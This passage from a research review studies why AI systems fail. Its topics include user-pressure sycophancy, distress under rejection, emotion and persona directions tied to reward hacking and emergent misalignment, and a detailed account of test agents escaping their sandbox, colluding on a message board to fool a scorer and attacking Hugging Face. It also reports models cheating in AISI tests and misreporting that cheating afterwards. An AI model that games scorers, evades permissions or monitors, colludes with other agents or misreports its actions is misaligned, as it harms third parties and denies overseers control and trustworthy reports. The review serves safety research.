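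No model backed down after a single sceptical message about climate change. Llama used assertive phrases almost three times as often as with a neutral user. Qwen used them somewhat more often, in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Messages that expressed concern but no scepticism had almost no effect on any of them, so the models weren't simply reacting to a more engaged user.

Cheon then trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The table compares the probes' accuracy with the models' behaviour. The last column uses a different scale from the first and covers conversations in which the user became more sceptical over five turns.

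| Model | Change in assertive phrases, one message | Best probe accuracy | Change in assertiveness, five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.119 | 100% | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.054 | 100% | −0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.002 | 72% | +0.17 |

Cheon concludes that Qwen recognises the scepticism and holds its position, while Mistral seems robust only because it mostly fails to represent the scepticism. If so, both models could score well on a behavioural test for different reasons.

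The evidence for this is limited. Judging by the confidence intervals, Cheon tested each probe on only about 50 examples. The sceptical prompts also contained words that the neutral ones lacked, so a probe could succeed by detecting those words even if the model did not represent the user's attitude. A better test would train the probe on some ways of expressing doubt and test it on others. Qwen, the supposedly sturdier model, also lost the most assertiveness over five turns.

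Cheon tested for causation by inserting Llama's activations from a neutral prompt while it processed a sceptical one. This restored the neutral behaviour in 50% of cases, or 83% of the cases where the two prompts had produced different answers. The result was not statistically significant, and Cheon relies on the probes instead.

The behavioural results are more useful for showing how averages can mislead. Llama's overall assertiveness barely changed over five turns, but it fell on questions of fact (−0.38) and rose when Llama corrected myths (+0.50). After one sceptical message, Llama corrected climate myths more assertively (+0.133) but vaccine myths less assertively (−0.050), so a test confined to climate change would have missed the decline on vaccines.

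### Repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied what happens when a user keeps rejecting a model's answers. They gave nine models from seven families number puzzles with no solution, along with factual questions, requests for opinions and ordinary user prompts. Whatever the model answered, they replied that it was wrong. Another model scored each response from 0 (no distress) to 10 (incoherent breakdown). A second judge scored 260 responses, and 78% of those scores were within one point of the first judge's.

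Google's Gemma and Gemini models behaved very differently from the rest. Over 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5, compared with under 1% for every model outside these two families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Some of its responses were abject apologies, and others broke down into repeated sad faces. The eight-turn test used only neutral rejections, so hostility wasn't needed to produce these results.

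Google's models may not be the only ones with this problem. In an earlier, less formal test, 20.3% of responses from Phi-4 Multimodal, a small Microsoft model, scored at least 5 by the fifth turn, compared with 34.2% for Gemma. Phi-4's responses were much less coherent, and the researchers left it out of the main study.

#### Where Gemma parted from the others

Soligo and colleagues compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo before and after post-training. Base models, which have only been through pretraining, don't reliably take part in a chat, so the researchers gave each model the beginning of a response to continue. They took these openings from 20 of Gemma's distressed responses and reworded them to remove Gemma's style. Some openings ended after 20 tokens, before any emotional language, and others ended where it first appeared.

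The base models behaved much alike, and none had an average score above 1.5 on number puzzles. Post-training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. Gemma's base model produced high-distress continuations of the neutral openings 2% of the time and its post-trained version 6%, while the post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did.

This is about as close as research on released models has come to explaining why one system failed under stress when similar ones didn't. The three families were similar before post-training and different after it, so post-training is the likely source of the difference. But the researchers don't know which part of it is responsible, because Google hasn't released the details. They suggest studying what in OLMo's more open training reduces distress. To meet Hesslow's conditions, someone would also have to give Gemma's base model another family's post-training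 and see whether the distress disappeared.

#### A small amount of further training

Adding reassurance to Gemma's prompts helped only partly. It lowered the average score on three-turn puzzles from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored at least 5. The researchers therefore used the calmest of these responses as training data, with the reassurance removed from the prompts.

They first trained Gemma to imitate 650 calm responses, which didn't reduce its distress. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$. If $y_c$ is the calm response and $y_d$ the distressed one, DPO minimises

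$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_d\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Imitation only makes calm responses more likely, while DPO widens the gap in likelihood between the calm response and the distressed one. This may matter because some "calm" responses weren't very calm. One that the judge scored 0 includes "I feel terrible".

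DPO with only 280 pairs reduced the average share of high-distress responses from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, and two-thirds of the distressed responses in them scored only 3. Even so, the improvement extended to other kinds of question, hostile users and longer conversations. Gemma's scores on tests of maths, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't fall.

The new model was much less likely to become distressed but not much better at recovering. When the researchers made it continue from near the end of a very distressed response, 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5, about the same as for the base model. Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness in shallow safety training.

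#### Changing the tone or the state behind it

Training a model to sound calm could hide a problem without removing it. Soligo and colleagues therefore looked for negative emotion inside Gemma. They used about 1,200 words for basic emotions and measured how strongly the activation $h$ at each layer favoured each word as output. For a set $E$ of words for one emotion, the basic score is

$$s_E(h)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{w\in E}\frac{u_w^\top h-\mu_w}{\sigma_w}$$

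where $u_w$ is the direction that makes the model produce word $w$, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of $u_w^\top h$ on ordinary conversations. They also removed changes that affected random words equally.

Averaged over 12 distressed conversations, negative emotions in Gemma's middle layers peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal, and they were already high before the first emotional word. When the DPO-trained model processed the same text, the peak was about 0.5. Training only the layers from the 40th onwards had little effect on distress, while training a few layers around the 30th worked nearly as well as training all of them. This suggests that DPO changed more than the model's tone, since training the later layers might have been enough to change tone alone.

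These results suggest that DPO changed more than the final choice of words. But the score is based on emotion words, so it could miss a state that affects behaviour without making those words more likely. The researchers concede that hidden emotions would be hard to detect because there is no independent way to check for them. They worry more about future models that might learn to suppress signs of distress while still acting on it.

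### Desperation and cheating

Gemma's distress mostly affected its tone, but Anthropic's research links an internal representation of desperation to misconduct. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) summarises that research and challenges its interpretation.

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They used the model's activations on these stories to find a direction for each emotion. The directions also activate on ordinary text, whether it describes a fictional character, the user or the model itself. They seem to track whichever emotion is relevant at the moment, not a lasting mood.

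Steering the model towards desperation increased reward hacking, in which a model passes the test of success without doing the intended task. The model's text showed no sign of desperation, so a monitor that reads only tone would miss this reward hacking. Steering the model away from calm also increased reward hacking, but the text became agitated, with capital letters and an explicit intention to cheat, which such a monitor would catch.

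Anthropic then used these directions to examine Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In one episode, activity along the desperation direction rose as the model's attempts to prove a statement failed, and fell when the model settled on a trivial shortcut. It rose again briefly when the model doubted that the shortcut would work. Activity along the hope and satisfaction directions increased as the model presented its incorrect proof.

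#### An emotion or a description of the situation

Anthropic calls these representations functional emotions. Peiris proposes that they instead partly measure how the model represents its situation, such as whether it has few options left or is being watched. People use emotional language to describe such situations, so a direction built from emotional stories would pick up part of that representation. On this view, desperation falls when the model finds a shortcut because the model now has a way out.

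Peiris points to experiments on destructive actions by Mythos Preview, in which steering the model towards positive emotions made such actions more common, while steering it towards negative ones made it stop and think. Steering towards personality traits such as perfectionism had a similar effect to negative emotions. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that negative emotions cause misconduct, but they make sense if paranoia and perfectionism both put the model in a context that calls for care. A developer who made a model calmer to prevent cheating could therefore make it more reckless.

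Some of Peiris's other arguments are weaker. A model's satisfaction at an incorrect proof needn't count against functional emotions, since people also feel satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Peiris also claims that steering towards desperation changed the model's tone but not its behaviour, the reverse of the result reported earlier in the same paper.

Better evidence could come from episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions. In one, it worked around a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself. Anthropic reported that features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, but it did not report activity along the emotion directions. If that activity did not change, a monitor based on emotions would have missed the episode. Peiris also proposes checking whether features for reward hacking become active before desperation does. If they do, that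 would suggest that desperation accompanies the decision to cheat but doesn't cause it.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the emotion directions. It uses static word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Averaging these vectors over a story identified its emotion from 12 options 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11.2% for always choosing the most common emotion. This worked even though the writer of the stories was not allowed to name the emotion. A story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest contains many other words that suggest desperation.

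Reading an emotion from a model's activations doesn't show that the model represents anything beyond associations between words. Steering, which means shifting the activations along a chosen direction, gives stronger evidence, because word associations alone don't predict that it will make a model cheat more. It shows that the direction affects behaviour, even if "emotion" is the wrong name for it.

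*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to calling Claude's representations emotions. It argues that emotions in animals reorganise how the brain works, for instance by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, and that Claude's representations do nothing comparable. The brain activity behind human emotions also varies across people and situations, so a consistent direction for fear in Claude's activations looks more like knowledge of what "fear" means. For predicting failures, this dispute matters less than whether activity along that direction rises before misconduct.

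Threats and goal conflicts are harder to interpret, because they change both a model's situation and what it has reason to do. Järviniemi and colleagues showed that goal conflicts make unsanctioned behaviour more likely, but they measured only behaviour. According to Soligo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported internal signs of distress in Claude Opus 4.6 in some cases of conflicted reasoning. Peiris suggests also examining models in simulated international crises. In one such study, by Payne, three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations, but this result is not evidence of what the models represented internally at the time.

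### Character as a direction

Emotion directions describe a passing reaction. Other researchers have looked for representations of the characters a model can adopt, which they call personas. Their theory is that a model behaves badly when it starts to act like a different kind of person.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for traits such as sycophancy. A user describes a trait, and an automated process collects responses that show it and responses that don't. As with the refusal direction, the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two groups. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can monitor how far a model's activations extend along the vector or steer with it to strengthen or suppress the trait.

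Persona features come from sparse autoencoders, so researchers don't have to choose the traits in advance. They help explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that becomes more active after such training. Strengthening it made models misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. The feature's activity sometimes showed that training was causing misalignment before behavioural tests did.

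*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of responses and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This suggests that models learn bad characters in pretraining and that later training only has to make them more active.

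If that is right, the relevant directions should exist before the harmful training starts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting them before that training and comparing their effects with those of random directions. Extracting them early gives better evidence of a cause, because a direction taken from a model that already misbehaves could be a consequence of the misbehaviour.

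*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes an experiment to distinguish this from a shift towards a bad character. Researchers would give a model harmful training while also training it to preserve its answers when playing various characters. If the assistant still became harmful, a shift in character would be enough to explain the change.

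### Drifting away from the assistant

Training can change a model's character permanently, but a conversation may also change it temporarily. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations for each role, as well as its activations when it behaved normally, as an assistant. The assistant axis is the direction from the average of the role activations to the normal assistant activations.

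In all three models, the main difference between roles ran roughly along this axis. Evaluators and reviewers were near the assistant, and bards and ghosts were far from it. Steering base models with the axis from post-trained models made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters the model learned in pretraining.

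Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. In two conversations, a model misbehaved even though the user had not tried to make it do so. Qwen encouraged one user's belief in a new theory of machine consciousness and said "You're not losing touch with reality", and Llama encouraged a distressed user who wanted to leave the world behind.

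Drift doesn't always lead to harm. The researchers gave models a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The models' position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers, so distance is better understood as a risk factor than as a measure of bad character.

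#### Keeping the model near the assistant

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ for how far activations extend along the axis. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, the new activation is

$$h'=h-\min(v^\top h-\tau,\,0)\,v$$

If $\tau=5$ and the activation extends only 2 along the axis, the formula adds $3v$. If it extends 6, the formula adds nothing. Ordinary steering shifts every activation, while this method, called activation capping, shifts only those that are too far from the assistant along the axis.

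The researchers capped eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, then tested both models on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a harmful character. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. In the conversations with vulnerable users, capping led the models to suggest contact with other people. However, the researchers tried many combinations of layers and limits on these tests and reported the best, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

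Capping removes drift along this axis, the supposed cause, and much of the failure, which comes close to meeting Hesslow's second condition. But about 40% of the harmful answers remained, so drift can't be the whole cause. The experiment also doesn't explain differences between models, because all three drifted in the same kinds of conversation.

### Character, cues or the test

Gemma's distress looks like a fairly stable trait. It appeared with puzzles, factual questions and ordinary prompts, and training on puzzles alone reduced it in all three. Llama's response to sceptics looks less stable, since it became firmer about climate myths and weaker about vaccine myths.

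Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a model's position on the assistant axis depends more on what the user has just said than on how far the model had already drifted. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. In one conversation, Qwen had adopted the role of a criminal, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the assistant. It then refused a harmful request about half the time, although it had answered similar ones before.

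Gemma, Qwen and OLMo all received the same kind of rejections, so cues alone can't explain why the models differ. Their base models reacted similarly, so post-training must have changed how they respond to those cues. A model's character may be little more than the way post-training taught it to respond to certain situations. An experiment could keep the user's rejections in a conversation but replace Gemma's earlier distressed replies with calm ones. If Gemma then stayed calm, its own words were probably the cue that made its distress grow.

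The test setting is harder to rule out as an explanation. Real users seldom reject every answer to an impossible puzzle, and a model might treat the exchange as a game or a role. Soligo and colleagues concede that their behavioural results can't show whether a model is role-playing, has a coherent internal state, or is reproducing a pattern learned from human writing. The press has reported Gemini criticising itself and deleting a user's project in ordinary use, which suggests that such behaviour isn't confined to tests. But those reports include no activation measurements, so they don't show whether the same internal states were involved.

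## Case reports from real use and from tests that went wrong

Some failures happen outside any planned experiment. Investigators then have to work backwards from one outcome, and the obvious explanation may be wrong.

### A car that stopped for no visible reason

During tests, a self-driving car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and its safety operator assumed the cone was the reason. The research team, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again. By Hesslow's second condition, the cone did not explain the stop.

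*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Tomov and Shah, *Nature*, 2026; preprint 2024) describes a car whose planner is a neural network that turns sensor data into a path. The researchers added a layer of concepts that people can understand, such as "close to another vehicle", between the network and its final decision. The system calculates the path from these concepts, so they are part of the decision rather than an explanation added afterwards. Near a cone, the concept for a stopped vehicle was highly active, although there was no such vehicle.

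Removing the cone ruled out one explanation but didn't prove the other. The evidence is better for a second place where the car kept stopping, near a passenger pick-up area. The concept "close to another vehicle" was active there. When the driver changed the car's position relative to some parked cars, the concept became less active and the car drove on, but moving the car also changed the rest of its view.

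In another case, a separate backup system stopped the car safely for a cyclist. The bicycle concept was almost inactive, and closer analysis showed that the main planner had largely missed the cyclist and had plotted a path towards a collision. A behavioural test would still count the stop as a success, so two cars could have equally good records around cyclists even if one of them depended entirely on its backup.

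The inactive concept would be weak evidence by itself. The Czech portal Centrum.cz reports that the system was worse at detecting bicycles than other concepts, so the concept might have stayed inactive even if the planner had registered the cyclist. The path towards a collision is more convincing, because the car would have followed it without the backup.

Motional says the planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", so these cases don't show how often its current cars make such mistakes. Several of the researchers had ties to Motional, and a patent application covers the technology.

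### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can use a specified flaw in a program to break into it. The agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access.

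*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 records of individual runs. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. They found that agents had begun leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data.

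Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours. They could work out the flag for any task without breaking into the program. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool that scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

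#### Which agents took part

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were already established on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined. Agents that found the board during the attack also tended to join soon afterwards. Taking part therefore seems to have depended largely on being on the board during the attack, and the earlier totals do not mean that about 500 agents refused to join.

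Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues systematically compared the agents that joined the attack with those that did not. One agent called the attack malicious in its reasoning and decided to avoid it, but the investigators don't explain why it differed from the hundreds that joined. The few dozen established agents that stayed out would make a good comparison group, since they had access to the same board at the same time. Researchers could check whether these agents had easier tasks, less time left or different messages to read.

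Agents in both groups recognised that the attack was wrong, and many that joined had noted that it was outside their task. One of these reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents sometimes objected to a particular action. When one asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. The agent that vetoed it had apparently also found working Hugging Face logins and shared them with the board. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

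#### Why some agents reached the board

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and most never used the board. The reports give better evidence about the difference between the agents that used it and those that didn't. OpenAI's evaluations included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

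Agents don't choose their own tasks, so this comparison is closer to an experiment than most incident evidence. But an agent with an unsolvable task may keep working longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. Difficulty may matter because it changes what an agent tries, or because it gives the agent more time to come across the board.

Unsolved tasks are also not quite the same as impossible ones. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, but only 22% of the tasks have never been solved by any model. If both figures are right, models have sometimes produced correct answers to impossible tasks, presumably by cheating.

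The kind of model may have mattered too. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the internal one to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The published reports don't show whether this training made the difference, because they don't give the total number of agents that ran on each model. Without those totals, readers can't calculate how likely agents on each model were to reach the board.

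Among agents that did reach it, Wijk and colleagues had records of 1,074 running on the internal model and 122 running on Sol. If the rounded shares of the attackers are right, about 60% of those on the internal model joined the attack, compared with about 30% of those on Sol. Wijk and colleagues don't make this rough comparison themselves, and the gap could simply reflect when each group was running.

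#### Looking for answers or for the scorer

In an early account in July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that learning how the scorer worked was apparently the more important motive. They had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels per agent.

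| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to label each agent with one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find solutions online.

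How to prevent such an attack depends on the agent's goal. Keeping answers off the internet might stop an agent that is looking for answers, but not one that is trying to find out how its work will be graded. Telling agents accurately how the scorer worked might have removed one reason for the attack, though it would also have made cheating easier.

#### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. It also cites training as a cause, because models had sometimes earned rewards by cheating, which made them more likely to cheat again. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to access it, copied it and received the reward.

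OpenAI searched records of past training to check this explanation and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to use. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant in that run, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this behaviour spread from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents helped models succeed.

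The timing supports OpenAI's account, but other things also change during training. For example, models become more skilled and can find more ways around a restriction. OpenAI could check the cause more directly by training a second copy without rewards for cheating and giving it the same test.

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's released products. The sparse instructions used in research may therefore have been one reason for the attack.

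However, the experiment changed the instructions and the software together, and it may not have used the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away. It also shows a way to suppress the behaviour but doesn't explain why the models learned it. Instructions don't always suffice either, since Astra occasionally attacked out-of-scope systems in AISI's simulation even after AISI clarified the limits.

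Parts of the incident were not unusual, although OpenAI calls it an outlier and the full combination may have been rare. Agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May, and several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved generally tended to create such message boards. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model, with different post-training, used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the package store. This makes it less likely that the problem was confined to one unusual model, although the second group had the earlier agents' material to help them.

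### Cheating in AISI's tests

AISI has looked for similar behaviour across its own cybersecurity tests, including those where nothing visibly went wrong. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, even if the model didn't intend to deceive. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and AISI checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified.

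Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking a system other than the target. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI infers that the details of training, including training for good behaviour, strongly affect cheating.

This is a reasonable inference, and OpenAI's incident is consistent with it because the internal model and Sol are similar in scale. But AISI compared finished models, so AISI can't tell which part of training matters.

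In AISI's most striking case, a configuration error had made a task impossible. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage and leaked no information. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

The parallel with the Hugging Face attack supports the idea that impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but AISI doesn't report how often models cheated on impossible tasks compared with solvable ones. Testers could give the same model two versions of a task that differ only in whether a legitimate solution exists. If impossibility is the trigger, the model should cheat much more on the impossible version.

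#### What models write about their own cheating

Investigators often rely on a model's written reasoning to explain an incident, but AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in that reasoning. Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

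When asked afterwards, models didn't reliably admit to the attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they acknowledged the action but claimed that the rules allowed it. AISI notes that this may be a misunderstanding, so a false account isn't necessarily a lie.

OpenAI, by contrast, says its models reason very explicitly about trying to deceive the automatic graders. Both findings could be correct, since the models and situations differed. Although OpenAI also looked at actions and final answers, it relied heavily on written reasoning to find misconduct in its training records, so it could more easily have missed cheating that the models did not write about. If models became more explicit about cheating during training, OpenAI might also have overestimated how much cheating increased.

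### How far to trust a case report

After an incident, earlier events look like clear warnings. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. In late June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store in the same way, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. It took the store offline, made some repairs and resumed the tests two days later.

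OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The discovery of administrator control seems serious even without hindsight. For the milder signs, we would need to know how often similar alerts came up when nothing was wrong. Otherwise, a company that treats them as warnings may stop many harmless tests, or ignore the alerts after too many false alarms.

Published cases are also a biased sample, because an attack that nobody outside the AI company notices is less likely to become public. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. Near misses are even easier to overlook. The stop for the cyclist looked like good driving from the outside. AISI reduces this bias by searching ordinary runs as well as dramatic ones, but its monitor can miss cheating, so its rates are lower limits.

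Most incidents also lack a control group. The Hugging Face attack had thousands of agents that could serve as one, but researchers outside OpenAI can't freely examine their records. They also can't rerun the internal model, which was locked away as a sensible precaution, so they can't return an agent to the moment it joined the attack, remove its peers' messages and see whether it still joins.

At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contain steps that the agents falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones would be harder to detect. The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators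 could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

Developers have a stake in how their failures are explained. Blaming a rare combination of events is less damaging to OpenAI than blaming its ordinary training. Using outside investigators partly addresses this conflict of interest. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues over a thousand unredacted records and invited them back twice when they needed more data. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

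But OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that comes only from OpenAI.

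## Can an explanation forecast the next failure?

An explanation written after a failure usually fits that failure, because the researchers already knew what they had to explain. It is more credible if it also forecasts failures on inputs or models the researchers didn't use to develop it. In an example that Li and colleagues cite, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) inspected a model's attention patterns, predicted a specific way the model could fail, and confirmed the prediction with an input that works like a visual illusion.

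A good forecast should also be more accurate than forecasts that take less work to make. For example, a low probability assigned by a model to its own words may already be a sign that its answer is wrong. If that sign predicts errors well enough, studying the model's internal computation doesn't improve the forecast, though it may be useful for other purposes.

### Checking how the model reached its answer

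Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing how a model solves a task helps to forecast when it will get the task wrong. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on five tasks:

- given a sentence with two names, one of which it repeats, give the other name
- decide whether a price lies between two limits
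- name the country a city is in
- answer multiple-choice exam questions
- obey an instruction to hide all knowledge of Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from

Earlier research had identified some of the intermediate steps the model uses. In the price task, it checks the price against each limit. In the names task, it works out whether the answer is the first or the second name. Researchers know much less about how it answers the exam questions, which range from algebra to law and share little except their format.

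To find where the model stores a step, Huang and colleagues swapped part of its activations between two inputs. Let $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ be the activations for the two inputs, and let the rows of $Q$ be a few perpendicular directions of length one. The new activation is

$$h'=(I-Q^\top Q)\,h_{\text{base}}+Q^\top Q\,h_{\text{source}}$$

After the swap, everything along the directions in $Q$ comes from the second input, and the rest comes from the first. Suppose the first sentence names Anna and Ben, and the answer is Anna. The second names Carl and Dora, and the answer is Dora. If $Q$ captures the position of the answer, the swap should make the model answer "Ben", the second name in the first sentence. Training adjusts $Q$ so that swaps have the expected effect as often as possible.

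The researchers then used these directions to forecast errors in two ways. The first, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the step in its usual way. It copies the step's value from a new input into $k$ inputs that the model answers correctly, and scores the new input by

$$s=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i=y_i\right]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer to the $i$th known input after the copy, and $y_i$ is the answer it should give if the step works as usual. For example, if the model answered the new sentence with its second name, it should give the second name in every known sentence after the copy. If it does so in only four out of ten, the score is 0.4. With a score this low, the model probably reached its answer to the new sentence in some other way, which makes that answer more likely to be wrong.

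The second method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the step's value, such as "first" or "second", from the activations. Its score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A score of 0.98 suggests the model has clearly settled on a value, while 0.55 suggests it has not. This method takes less compute because it doesn't rerun the model on $k$ other inputs.

Neither method needs wrong answers for training, which is useful when failures are rare, but the researchers used some wrong answers to choose the best layers and other settings.

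### Results on altered inputs

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes, which learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. Like Li and colleagues, they used AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. A method can do well on this measure without estimating how likely any particular answer is to be right, because the measure depends only on ranking.

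Knowing the mechanism often added little on familiar inputs. An ordinary probe scored 0.955 on the price task, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. On the exam questions, the model's confidence scored 0.810 and simulation 0.785.

The researchers then altered the inputs in ten ways that left the tasks essentially unchanged but made the model less accurate. The table shows six of these alterations. For confidence and simulation, it gives the best version tested.

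| Alteration | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City question in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Distracting extra exam option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer book passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
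| Reworded book question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

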